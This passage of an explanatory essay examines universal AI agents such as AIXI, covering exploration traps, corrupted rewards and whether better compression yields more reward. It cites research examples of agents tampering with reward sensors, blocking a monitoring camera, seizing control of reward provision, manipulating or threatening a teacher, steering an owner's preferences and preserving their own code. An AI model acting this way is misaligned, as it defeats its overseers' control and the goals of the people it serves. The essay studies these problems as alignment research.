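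BayesExp and Inq seek information directly. They start with limited uncertainty about which environment they are in, so they have only a limited amount to learn and explore less and less. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq and proved that it is strongly optimal, which settled whether any agent could be. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, because some facts can be discovered only by taking many exploratory actions in a row. It decides at each step whether to continue, because committing to long expeditions would repeatedly ruin its value. BayesExp is not computable, but Leike and Hutter's paper on knowledge-seeking showed that a version of it is limit computable, as Solomonoff prediction is.

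*A Model-Free Universal AI* notes that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee a margin below 1/4. The two agents in the last row can, but they never stop exploring, so they keep losing some reward.

Another remedy is optimism, where the agent acts as if it were in the most favourable environment that still fits its experience. An optimistic agent would open the door in the first example to see whether the good outcome was real. Cohen and colleagues (2020) report that optimism gives weak optimality only in a restricted set of environments.

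All these methods change how the agent acts on its predictions, and none requires a better compressor. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* likewise recommends adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, to AIXI. Changing how the dogmatic agent explores would therefore do more to fix it than reducing its code length, which is already within half a byte of the ordinary mixture's.

### The price of trying everything

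Exploration is dangerous if some mistakes are permanent. Leike and colleagues proved that the average reward Thompson sampling loses shrinks to zero over time, but only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Asymptotic optimality doesn't require an agent to be careful. If the agent falls into a trap that no policy could escape, every action is equally bad, so it counts as optimal from then on.

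Cohen and colleagues proved that if no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever, then any strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or reach a point where it can no longer cause its own destruction. They call the second outcome being incapacitated, because an agent in the real world would have to lose a great many abilities before it could no longer harm itself. A slightly weaker result holds for weakly optimal agents. For Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, the conclusions hold even without the assumption about maximal reward.

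The proof shows that such an agent has to try everything. Suppose it has tried some sequence of actions five times in a situation that keeps recurring. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which the sixth try leads to maximal reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent must do well in that environment too, so it must try again. The same argument applies to the seventh try and every later one. If each try carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

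As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump. Given this result, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worth it.

A possible solution is to have another policy do the exploring. Hutter proved in 2002 that if AIXI learns from a history that another policy produced, it will learn to act optimally whenever any policy could do so from that history. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI*, AIQI lacks this property. AIQI learns how much reward each action brings when the other policy chooses the later actions, and this can differ from what the action would bring if AIQI chose them.

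Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor. It does so more often when it expects to learn more about the environment and the mentor's behavior. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. The mentor need not be an expert. In a simple test environment with traps, Mentee outperformed both a weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

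This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, because Mentee may never discover something much better that its mentor would not try. Mentee is also only as safe as its mentor. Cohen and colleagues write that if the task is flying, the mentor should be a pilot. A pilot already knows which manoeuvres are too dangerous to try, and an agent without that knowledge could get it from its own data only by trying them.

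## The view that the goal is the hard part

Nearly all the agents so far received a reward at each step, a number that measured how well they were doing. AIXI's equation doesn't specify where this number comes from. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, whose reward combines its own "well-being", such as its battery level, with rewards and punishments from a teacher. For a chess program, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. In both cases, a person has to decide what to reward before AIXI can choose an action.

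Compressing enwik9 doesn't produce such a number, and simplicity doesn't determine a goal either. Replacing every reward r with 1 − r makes an environment program only a few bits longer, but it turns the best policy into the worst.

The goal is easy to specify in chess, because a few lines of code can recognise checkmate. People who think the goal is the hard part argue that most of what we want from machines is much harder to write down.

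### The room and the sensor

Designers can reward the wrong thing. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that Amodei and Clark trained on a boat-racing game. The agent scored highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets again and again, but it lost every race.

But even if every reward so far has been exactly what the designers intended, the agent may pursue something else, because many goals agree with the same past rewards. Suppose a robot cleans a room each day. In the evening a sensor checks the floor and sends a reward of 1 if it reads "clean" and 0 otherwise, and so far it has always been right. Two programs explain the rewards:

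- Program C gives a reward of 1 when the room is clean.
- Program S gives a reward of 1 when the sensor reads "clean".

If C is two bits shorter than the other program, C has weight 0.8 and the other has 0.2. Each reward has the same probability under both programs, so another thousand days of cleaning won't change these weights, and better compression of the past can't distinguish the two programs.

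They disagree once the robot finds that it can tape a photograph of a clean floor over the sensor. Suppose actually cleaning the floor succeeds on 90% of days.

| Action | Reward under C (weight 0.8) | Reward under S (weight 0.2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tape over the sensor | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

With a horizon of one day, the robot cleans. With a horizon of 100 days, cleaning every day is worth 90, while trying the photograph once and then keeping to whichever method works better is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 99 = 91.3. So the robot tries the photograph, as it would with any horizon longer than 36 days. Since the reward actually comes from the sensor, the photograph works, and the robot never cleans again.

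Exploration has corrected a false belief here, as it should. S correctly describes where the robot's rewards come from. A better predictor would have given S more weight from the start and taped over the sensor sooner. The designers hoped the robot would act on C, which makes a false prediction.

The designers could watch the robot and send the rewards themselves, but then they would be the sensor. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue more generally that if people send a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that". The agent then has an incentive to take control of the reward. Cohen and colleagues say the argument needs a few assumptions, including that the agent is advanced and plans in an unknown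 environment.

*MONA* (2025) includes a small test environment of this kind. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, so their own score, which the agent never sees, is 1 for the first box and −1 for each later one. The agent can block the camera with a box first and then push in two boxes, which earns it a reward of 2 but a score of 0 from the designers.

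### The delusion box

*Delusion Box* recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau (2011) formalized a similar argument in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. In their setup, all observations pass through a box before they reach the agent, and at every step the agent chooses both an action and a program for the box. The program can leave the observations unchanged or replace them with any others.

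Ring and Orseau considered four agents that plan and learn in the same way but have different *utility functions*, which are rules that assign a number to every history.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward in its percepts | Sets the reward to 1 permanently |
| Goal-seeker | Reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as soon as possible | Produces the shortest series of observations that meets the goal |
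| Prediction-seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a predictable series |
| Knowledge-seeker | How many possible environments it can rule out | Avoids constant use of it |

For the reinforcement learner, let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p · r + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. This threshold is about 67% if r is 0.5 and about 91% if r is 0.9.

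The prediction-seeker matters most for Hutter's argument, because its goal is close to what the Hutter Prize scores. It predicts almost perfectly by shutting out the world, and its observations would then compress to almost nothing. Entrants to the prize can't do the same, because Hutter chose the file they have to compress.

The knowledge-seeker is the only one of the four agents that behaves as intended. It learns nothing from observations it has programmed, so it prefers real ones. This makes it a good explorer, but, like a compressor, it doesn't aim for a clean room. Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and they assume that the agent has already become fairly sure that the box exists.

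### Hutter on drugs and teachers

In 2012 Hutter compared hacking the reward system to taking drugs. He wrote that AIXI would likely not do it, because the long-term reward would be small if the agent died, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau.

Their paper gives good reason to doubt his answer. Drugs can ruin a person's health and judgement, but a reinforcement learner with a delusion box can still reason and receive information about the world. Ring and Orseau also studied agents whose code the environment can read and rewrite. In a simplified case, the best policy for the reinforcement learner is the same as for an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. Once the learner has fixed its reward at 1, it only has to keep its code intact to continue receiving that reward.

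The prospect of death may not restrain AIXI for long either. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that, under certain conditions, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it follows shrinks to zero, whatever the true risk. It may still rate actions it doesn't take as deadly. An AIXI that never tried the drug might therefore continue to rate it as deadly, while one that survived the first doses would rate it as less and less risky.

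Hutter also raised the possibility that AIXI would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward, but he didn't say how likely this was. He thought the answers to many such questions would depend on the agent's upbringing. He later became much more pessimistic. In an article for The Decoder about their 2022 paper, he and Cohen wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

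### Learning what to value

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposes an agent that doesn't maximise reward at all. It has a pool of candidate utility functions and treats the right one as something to learn. The value it gives to a complete history h is

Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h),

where P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given everything in h.

Suppose the cleaning robot works this way and assigns a probability of 0.8 to "the room is clean" and 0.2 to "the sensor reads 'clean'". Taping the photograph over the sensor is again worth 0.2, and cleaning 0.9. AIXI would try the photograph anyway, because it would learn from the next reward which program was true. Dewey's agent can learn from that reward only if P(U | h) depends on it. If the designers have written P so that a reward from a covered sensor doesn't change the probabilities, the robot would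 give up 0.7 and learn nothing, so it keeps cleaning.

The difficulty is now in writing P(U | h), the rule for what counts as evidence about values. A mistake in that rule could be as harmful as a mistake in the reward.

An agent that learns values can also have a reason to influence what it learns. Suppose a robot will ask its owner tomorrow whether to clean the attic, where it succeeds half the time, or the hall, where it succeeds 90% of the time. If the robot will judge its success by her answer, it gains by steering her towards the hall. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when this problem arises for some types of agent and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

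Bill Hibbard suggested defining utility on the agent's model of the world instead of on its observations. Covering the sensor with a photograph of a clean room then doesn't make the room in the model any cleaner. But the agent needs an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges this with the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This approach makes prediction more important, because the agent can't pursue a clean room unless it can tell whether the room is clean. The designers also have to identify which part of the agent's learned model represents the room.

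### What a prediction leaves open

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, adapt AIXI to pursue a much wider class of goals. They replace the sum of rewards with any *continuous* utility function, which roughly means that events in the distant future can't change the utility by much. Without a condition like this, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once, for a reward of 1 − 1/t at step t. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that never presses the button gets nothing.

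Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide how the agent should interpret programs in its mixture that stop producing percepts. A common interpretation is that the agent has died. They argue that it is just as natural to treat the program as making no prediction about what follows, and to assign the unknown remainder the lowest possible value.

The example has two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time it is taken there is a 50% chance that the percepts stop before the reward arrives. The first step's reward counts for half its value, the second's for a quarter, and so on.

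| Policy | Value if silence means death | Value if silence means the worst possible rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The last column uses the worst possible reward in this environment, which is 1. The better policy therefore depends on the interpretation, even though the predictions and rewards are the same. The two interpretations agree when the lowest possible reward is 0.

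Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that silence usually means death, and they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. Their work lets AIXI have a goal that a user specifies, which they think could matter for AI safety, but the user still has to specify that goal.

### When the reward is wrong

Everitt and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, study agents whose *observed reward* may differ from the *true reward*. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

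They first prove that the problem has no solution if the possible faults are unrestricted. Every rule for the true reward has an opposite, which gives 0.1 where the first gives 0.9, and a suitable sensor fault can make the two rules look identical to the agent. The agent's true rewards under the two rules add up to 1 at every step, so any policy that does well under one does badly under the other. The robot may suspect that the shower reading is false, but if it bakes cakes instead, the cake reading could be the false one.

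Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier. The agent can go anywhere and stay there, most states have a reasonable true reward, and only a few give false readings. They compared an agent that maximises observed reward with one that has the same beliefs but maximises expected true reward. Both do terribly in the worst case, where, with ten states that might be faulty, each can lose 0.9 per step forever. The second agent fails despite having the right goal, because it can't tell from its data which readings are false.

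It helps if the agent can get information about a state from somewhere else. An ordinary reinforcement learner finds out how good the shower is only by standing in it, where the sensor fails. If the robot could hear about the shower in other rooms, it could compare the reports. When at most two rooms distort what it hears, reports from five rooms are enough, because at least three will be correct and agree. Everitt and colleagues prove that under conditions like these an agent can learn the true reward of every state, and that the average loss of an agent that maximises true reward then shrinks to zero.

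Such information could come from careful human evaluations or from stories, since novels and news reports describe which actions people approve of. The proof covers distortions that depend on where the agent is, but not a bias that runs through all the stories. An agent might also still find a place where it hears only stories about its own greatness.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to treating text prediction as intelligence. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called having a goal "the essence of intelligence". When Patel suggested that language models have the goal of predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), Sutton replied, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." A predictor does not influence the tokens it receives. He also argued that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing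 to say, so a language model has nothing to check its knowledge against.

This objection applies even more clearly to a Hutter Prize entry, which only has to reproduce a fixed file. It is weaker against language models also trained with rewards. Patel pointed out that models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that such systems can have the goal of finding a proof, but considered mathematics closer to planning than to learning about the physical world.

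In another reply, a commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* takes up John McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which Sutton had cited, as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. The commenter argues that these goals could be someone else's, as with an intelligent servant. A predictor could then contribute to intelligence by serving its user's goals. This is a fair defence of Hutter's interest in compression, but it leaves the choice of goal to the user.

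Sutton's own theory of reinforcement learning has a place for a goal, which text prediction lacks, but it too leaves open what the goal should be. "The reward function is arbitrary," he told Patel. For a chess player the reward is winning, and for a squirrel it is perhaps getting nuts.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose that agents learn from *grounded* rewards, which measure the consequences of an action, instead of from experts who judge the action in advance. For example, people who have eaten a cake know more about it than an expert who has only read the recipe. If a user asks for help getting fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward. The user's satisfaction would then guide changes to the network, so people could correct a bad reward before it did much damage.

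Grounded rewards handle the first problem, rewarding the wrong thing, better than a fixed formula would, but they help much less with the second. A step counter is a sensor, and so is a user's report of satisfaction. An agent that can influence the report has the same reason to do so as the robot had to tape over its sensor. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment", and one response is titled *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

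### Knowing a goal and having it

A defender of the prediction view can answer that reward is one more thing to predict. AIXI predicts reward along with everything else, AIQI predicts only reward, and Sutton himself describes reward as "a small, crucial part" of an agent's model of the world. But in the sensor example, an agent that predicts its rewards perfectly will still tape over the sensor.

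A better answer is that human text is full of information about what people want. Wikipedia describes crimes, medical treatments, court rulings and apologies. A compressor can better predict how an article on a scandal continues if it models what people consider scandalous. A good enough model of such text could predict that the robot's owner would object to the photograph. This makes the goal much easier to specify, since the designers don't have to write down everything people care about. Everitt and colleagues' result on stories also supports this answer, at least where the stories are reliable.

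But an agent can know what people want without wanting it too. A con artist may understand his victim's wishes better than her friends do. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* sets out the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. If that is right, two agents could have the same excellent model of human wishes, and one could use it to help people while the other used it to deceive them.

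The designers would still have to connect the agent's goal to the right part of its model, which raises the sensor problem again. Wikipedia contains what people have written about their wishes, which usually but not always matches what they want. Where the two differ, a compressor saves bits by predicting what people wrote. An agent that took this as its goal could achieve it by changing what people write.

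## Does a lower prediction error guarantee more reward?

If an agent has the right goal and unlimited time to plan, only its predictor is left to improve. Conclusion (b) of Hutter's argument is that a predictor with a shorter code length will then bring the agent more reward. Something close to this can be proved for predictors that are already nearly perfect. With less accurate predictors, the agent can earn less reward by using the one with the shorter code length.

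### How far wrong a value can be

Suppose a policy acts for H steps and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its value lies between 0 and H, and a model with the wrong probabilities may overestimate or underestimate it. The *divergence* measures how wrong the probabilities are. It is the average extra code length needed to encode all the percepts of the H steps with the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. The formula below expresses it in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

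*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* contains the steps that lead from the divergence to the value:

1. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that the environment and the model give to any event, such as "the total reward is above 7".
2. If a quantity lies between 0 and 1, its expected value is the average, over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the probability that it exceeds t. At each threshold the environment and the model differ by at most D, so their expected values also differ by at most D. The total reward is H times such a quantity, so the two values differ by at most H × D.
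3. By a theorem called Pinsker's inequality, D is at most the square root of half the divergence.

Together these give

|true value − value under the model| ≤ H · √(divergence / 2).

With a divergence of 0.02 nats and 10 steps, the right-hand side is 10 × √0.01 = 1, so the model's estimate is off by at most 1 out of a possible 10.

The errors of all the steps add up in the divergence, so the limit gets worse quickly as the horizon grows. A model with an error of 0.002 nats per step has these limits:

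| Steps | Divergence (nats) | Largest possible error in the value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 1 out of 10 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 32 out of 100 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 out of 1,000 |

The formula gives no guarantee in the last row. Keeping the error over 1,000 steps within a tenth of the maximum would require the model to be off by no more than 0.00002 nats per step.

Real compressors probably fall far short of this. If Shannon's lower estimate for English text is right, the Hutter Prize record uses about 0.2 nats per character more than necessary. An agent whose model had that error at each step would have no guarantee beyond a horizon of ten steps. It might still do well, since the formula gives only the worst case.

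### The chosen policy and the best one

An agent that plans with a model follows the policy that looks best in the model, and it can lose up to twice the error the formula allows for a single policy. Suppose the best policy is truly worth 8 out of 10, but its value in the model is 7. Another policy is worth 6, but its value in the model is slightly above 7. The agent chooses the second policy and loses 2, although neither estimate was off by much more than 1. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) derive the general rule that the true loss is at most the error on the best policy plus the error on the chosen one, because the chosen policy's value in the model is at least as high as the best policy's.

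The divergence therefore has to be small under both policies, and each can go wrong in its own way.

The chosen policy is risky because the planner looks for whatever scores well in the model, even if the high score comes from a mistake in the model. For example, a racing simulator might be right about 99% of situations but let cars drive through one particular wall. A good enough planner will find that wall and plan to drive through it on every lap. The agent will discover the mistake when it hits the wall on the real track. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) warn of this kind of model, which is accurate on average but fails at one crucial step that a policy can exploit repeatedly.

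If an agent follows another policy because it is mistaken about the best one, it may never discover the mistake. This is how the dogmatic prior kept an agent from better actions.

Kearns and Singh's *simulation lemma*, from *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), applies to environments with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. If a model's rewards and transition probabilities are all accurate to within a small margin, its estimate of every policy's value will be nearly right. In their version, halving the error in these estimates takes transition probabilities that are four times as accurate.

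They also designed an algorithm that can often avoid learning the whole environment and may still collect nearly the maximum reward. The algorithm counts a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough, and treats everything else as a single unknown region. If the best policy stays among the known states, the model is accurate enough to find a policy nearly as good. Otherwise the best policy has a fair chance of entering the unknown region, and the agent can plan a route there and learn more.

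Later versions of the lemma have weaker requirements. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version for a model trained on existing data, with a second term for how much the agent's policy differs from the policy that collected the data. Neither version gives a guarantee for a model trained on enwik9, which contains no record of actions and their results.

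Lobel and Parr worked out the smallest limit on the value error that always holds. Their agent never stops, but each reward counts for slightly less than the one before. If each counts for 99% as much, with rewards of at most 1, the largest possible value is 100. If a model misplaces 1% of the probability at every step, the original lemma allows a value error of up to 99, because it counts another 1% at each step even after the model has no probability left to misplace. The correct limit is about 50.

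In their example of an environment that reaches this limit, a machine pays 1 at every step and never breaks, but the model gives it a 1% chance of breaking for good at each step. The machine is worth 100, but only about 50 according to the model. An agent with this model would trade the machine for one that reliably pays 0.6 per step, and lose 40. The model's error about breaking adds only 0.0145 bits per step to the code length.

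### A thousand bits per step

Each of these results limits how much an agent can lose with a given model. None of them ranks one model above another.

Suppose 1,000 new bits arrive at every step, and a perfect predictor could infer all of them from the history. Just before they arrive, the agent presses one of two buttons. One of the bits determines which button gives a reward of 1, and the other button gives 0. Model A predicts the other 999 bits perfectly but assigns this decisive bit a 50% chance of being 1. Model B perfectly predicts the decisive bit and 899 others, and assigns each of the remaining 100 a 50% chance of being 1.

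| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits it can't predict | The decisive one | 100 others |
| Code length per step | 1 bit | 100 bits |
| Reward per step | 0.5 | 1 |

The decisive bit and the button determine the reward, so the reward adds nothing to either model's code length. Over 1,000 steps, model A compresses the agent's experience into 99,000 fewer bits than the other model does, but the agent gets about half as much reward with model A.

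This is consistent with the formula, which guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 per step only if a model's divergence is at most 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits, for all 1,000 bits together. Model A's divergence is about 140 times this limit and model B's about 14,000 times, so the formula gives no guarantee for either. A developer who kept shortening A's code would eventually have to predict the decisive bit, which would double the reward, but shortening B's code from 100 bits to zero would not increase the reward.

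A model with limited capacity may be unable to produce both a short code and a good decision. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be read as a choice between two computer programs, each of which produces an 11-bit log. The first bit records whether the program succeeded, and the other ten are irrelevant to the decision.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
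|---|---|---|
| Chance that the success bit is 1 | 80% | 30% |
| Chance that each other bit is 1 | 10% | 90% |
| Single probability with the shortest code | 16% | 85% |

The model can only use one probability for all 11 bits of a program's log. The code is shortest when this probability is the average of the 11 true ones, which depends mostly on the ten irrelevant bits. Choosing by this model therefore always selects program 2, which gives 0.5 fewer successes per choice on average. If the same model were fitted to the success bit alone, it would use 80% for program 1 and 30% for program 2, which leads to the right choice. But it would then need about 22 bits to encode each log from program 1, compared with 7 when fitted to all 11 bits.

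### Objective mismatch

These examples are artificial, and lower prediction error might still go with higher reward in practice. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of this in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, which gave the problem its name. They used two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged robot run. They collected 1,000 models for the first task and 2,400 for the second, and compared each model's prediction accuracy with the reward an agent earned when it planned with that model.

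The result depended on the data used to score the predictions. Models that predicted better on data from expert runs tended to get more reward, but there was no clear trend on data spread over all possible situations. This is roughly what one would expect from the formula, which requires accuracy only in situations the best policy leads to.

Lambert and colleagues also took a model of the cart that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without harming the predictions. The reward fell to 98, while the model's code length on held-out data became slightly shorter. The agent's plans before and after were much the same except at one moment, when a small error in the model made the agent push the cart differently. The search proves that such models exist close to good ones, but it doesn't show how often ordinary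 training produces them.

One attempted remedy gave more weight in training to data close to an expert's run. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing what good behaviour looks like before the agent has learned it.

Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey proposed remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trace the problem to developers training the model for accuracy and the policy for reward. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, had proposed training both for the same quantity, a lower bound on the agent's expected reward. They point out that the mismatch can also help the agent, since an agent with an inaccurate model may happen to act in ways that never expose the model's errors.

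Dann and colleagues still aim for an accurate simulator, but focus on accuracy where it affects estimates of a policy's value. They set up a game in which one player adjusts the simulator and the other looks for the policy whose value the simulator gets most wrong. Finding that policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with the simulator's error as the reward. In their experiments on control tasks, this reduced the prediction error in the regions that matter by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in the simulator did almost as well as possible outside it. They still recommend minimising code length, averaged over the situations that relevant policies lead to.

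### Predicting less

Another response is to stop predicting things that don't affect the reward. Hutter himself took this route three years after he launched the prize.

In *Open Problems*, Hutter asked how well AIXI copes with observations that are complex but irrelevant. Random noise from a computable source doesn't harm Solomonoff's predictor, which learns that it is noise. The theorem doesn't cover observations without a computable source, even if their useful part is simple. In Hutter's smallest example, every second bit repeats the bit before it, and the remaining bits follow no computable rule. A child would soon predict the repeated bits, but in 2009 Hutter didn't know whether Solomonoff's predictor would. In 2011, Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that the predictor learns such patterns if one rescales its probabilities to add up to 1, but can fail otherwise.

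In the same month as his list of problems, Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a practical method, which he described as a scaled-down version of AIXI. The agent reduces its whole history to a *state*, a short summary of what matters. It considers many ways of doing this and keeps the one with the lowest cost. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) defines this cost as

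code length of the states + code length of the rewards.

The formula doesn't include the observations themselves. In the button example, suppose the decisive bit alternates between 0 and 1. If the agent uses a single state throughout, the states take no bits to encode, but the rewards look random and take 1,000 bits over 1,000 steps. If the state is the decisive bit, both states and rewards become predictable, and the total falls to the few dozen bits needed to store the estimated probabilities. If the state is a copy of all 1,000 bits, there are so many possible states that the agent can't learn how they follow one another. The total is therefore lowest when the state is the decisive bit, which is the summary the agent needs.

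This is still compression in the spirit of Hutter's theory, but it would score models A and B very differently from the Hutter Prize, which counts every bit of the file. Hutter explains the reason with the example of a robot with a camera. The robot can't predict each image precisely, and it doesn't need to.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) drop code length altogether in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Planning methods commonly start with a provisional value for each state and improve it step by step. Each step, called a Bellman update, replaces a state's value with the expected next reward plus the average provisional value of the following state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and provisional values if they give the same result for every such update. A planner that uses only those policies and values gets the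 same results from either model.

Dann and colleagues give the example of a room with a television showing static. A model that leaves out the television can't predict the static, but it gives the right value for every policy, as long as the static doesn't affect the reward. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that older methods ignore what the model is for, so they may model such details unnecessarily.

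Grimm and colleagues regard value equivalence as the principle behind several successful programs, including DeepMind's MuZero, which learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules. Like AIXI, MuZero plans with a learned model, but its developers trained the model to predict rewards, the eventual outcome and the moves that its own search would select. They did not train it to reproduce the board or the screen.

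Lee and colleagues go further and predict only the decision. Agents that write machine-learning programs normally have to run each one, sometimes for hours, to see how well it scores. Lee and colleagues' system instead reads two programs and gives the probability that each would score higher. A version of the earlier guarantee holds here. If ε is the extra code length, in nats, for recording which program won, then the system's probability of picking the winner is at most √(2ε) below that of the best possible system with the same information. With ε = 0.02, that is at most 20 percentage points. Because the code records only which program won, a model can't shorten it by predicting something irrelevant.

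After training on 5,000 pairs of programs that had been run, the system picked the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 new pairs, up from 54.5% before training. General-purpose language models were right 53% to 62% of the time. This comparison is limited evidence for predicting only which program is better, because the general-purpose models weren't trained on those 5,000 pairs. A fair test would also train a model to predict the full logs of the same runs.

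The system also has to predict the right quantity. Suppose one program always scores 0.6, while another scores 0.61 with a probability of 51% and 0 otherwise. The second program wins more often, but its average score is only 0.31. A system that accurately predicts which program is more likely to win would therefore choose the one with the lower average score.

### When any bit may matter

Deciding which details are irrelevant requires knowing what the agent will want. Hutter's robot can ignore small details of an image while driving a car, but when it is buying a painting, the same details may show whether the painting is an original or a copy. He concludes that essentially only a lossless summary could keep every feature that might turn out to be interesting, and such a summary would defeat its purpose.

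The best defence of predicting everything is that, as Dann and colleagues note, a model that gives the right probabilities for whole histories gives the right value for every possible reward function. As the set of goals grows, value equivalence also comes to require predicting everything. If the provisional value is 1 for one state and 0 for all others, the average in the Bellman update is the probability of reaching that state. A model that has to agree with the environment on all such updates therefore has to get every probability right.

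The result of the 1,000-bit example also changes when the agent has many goals. Suppose that each bit is equally likely to decide the reward in the agent's next task. Model A, which misses one bit, will earn an average of 0.9995 per step. Model B, which misses 100, will earn 0.95. Each extra bit that a model predicts now adds the same amount to the average reward, so the better compressor is also the better basis for action.

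That result depends on the tasks being spread evenly over the bits. If 20% of tasks depend on the bit that A misses and the rest are spread over the other bits, A earns 0.90 and B earns 0.96. Model A earns more than B only if fewer than about 9% of tasks depend on the bit it misses. People's goals are surely not spread evenly over everything a camera records. Far more of them depend on whether there is a child in the road than on the exact colour of the tarmac, though the tarmac may fill more of the picture and take more bits to store.

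The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence also weights reward rules unevenly. On most machines, a rule that bases reward on the first bit is shorter than one that bases it on the 618th, so it gets more weight. An agent that mispredicted the first bit could lose much more on this measure than one that mispredicted a hundred others.

How much this matters depends on whether the model has room for everything. A model that can learn all 1,000 bits has no reason to leave any out, and it will be ready for whatever task comes next. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) makes the related point that a model fitted closely to one task is often good enough for that task, but the mismatch becomes critical when the environment changes. Grimm and colleagues instead start with a model of limited capacity, where every detail it learns takes up room it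 could have used for something else. A Hutter Prize entry also has limited capacity, because its memory and time are restricted. It gains as much from saving a byte in the markup of a table as from saving one in the dose of a medicine.

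## Have better predictors made better agents?

Researchers designed most of the previous section's models, which compress well but act badly, to show what can go wrong. Ordinary progress on prediction might still make agents better. A clean test would change an agent's predictor, keep its planner and reward function the same, and measure whether the agent gets more reward. Few experiments do this, because better predictors tend to come with more search, different data or another kind of training.

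### A compressor joined to a sampled search

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes the first version of AIXI that an ordinary computer can run. The agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces Solomonoff's prior with context tree weighting (CTW), a compression method from the 1990s, and replaces expectimax with a Monte Carlo search.

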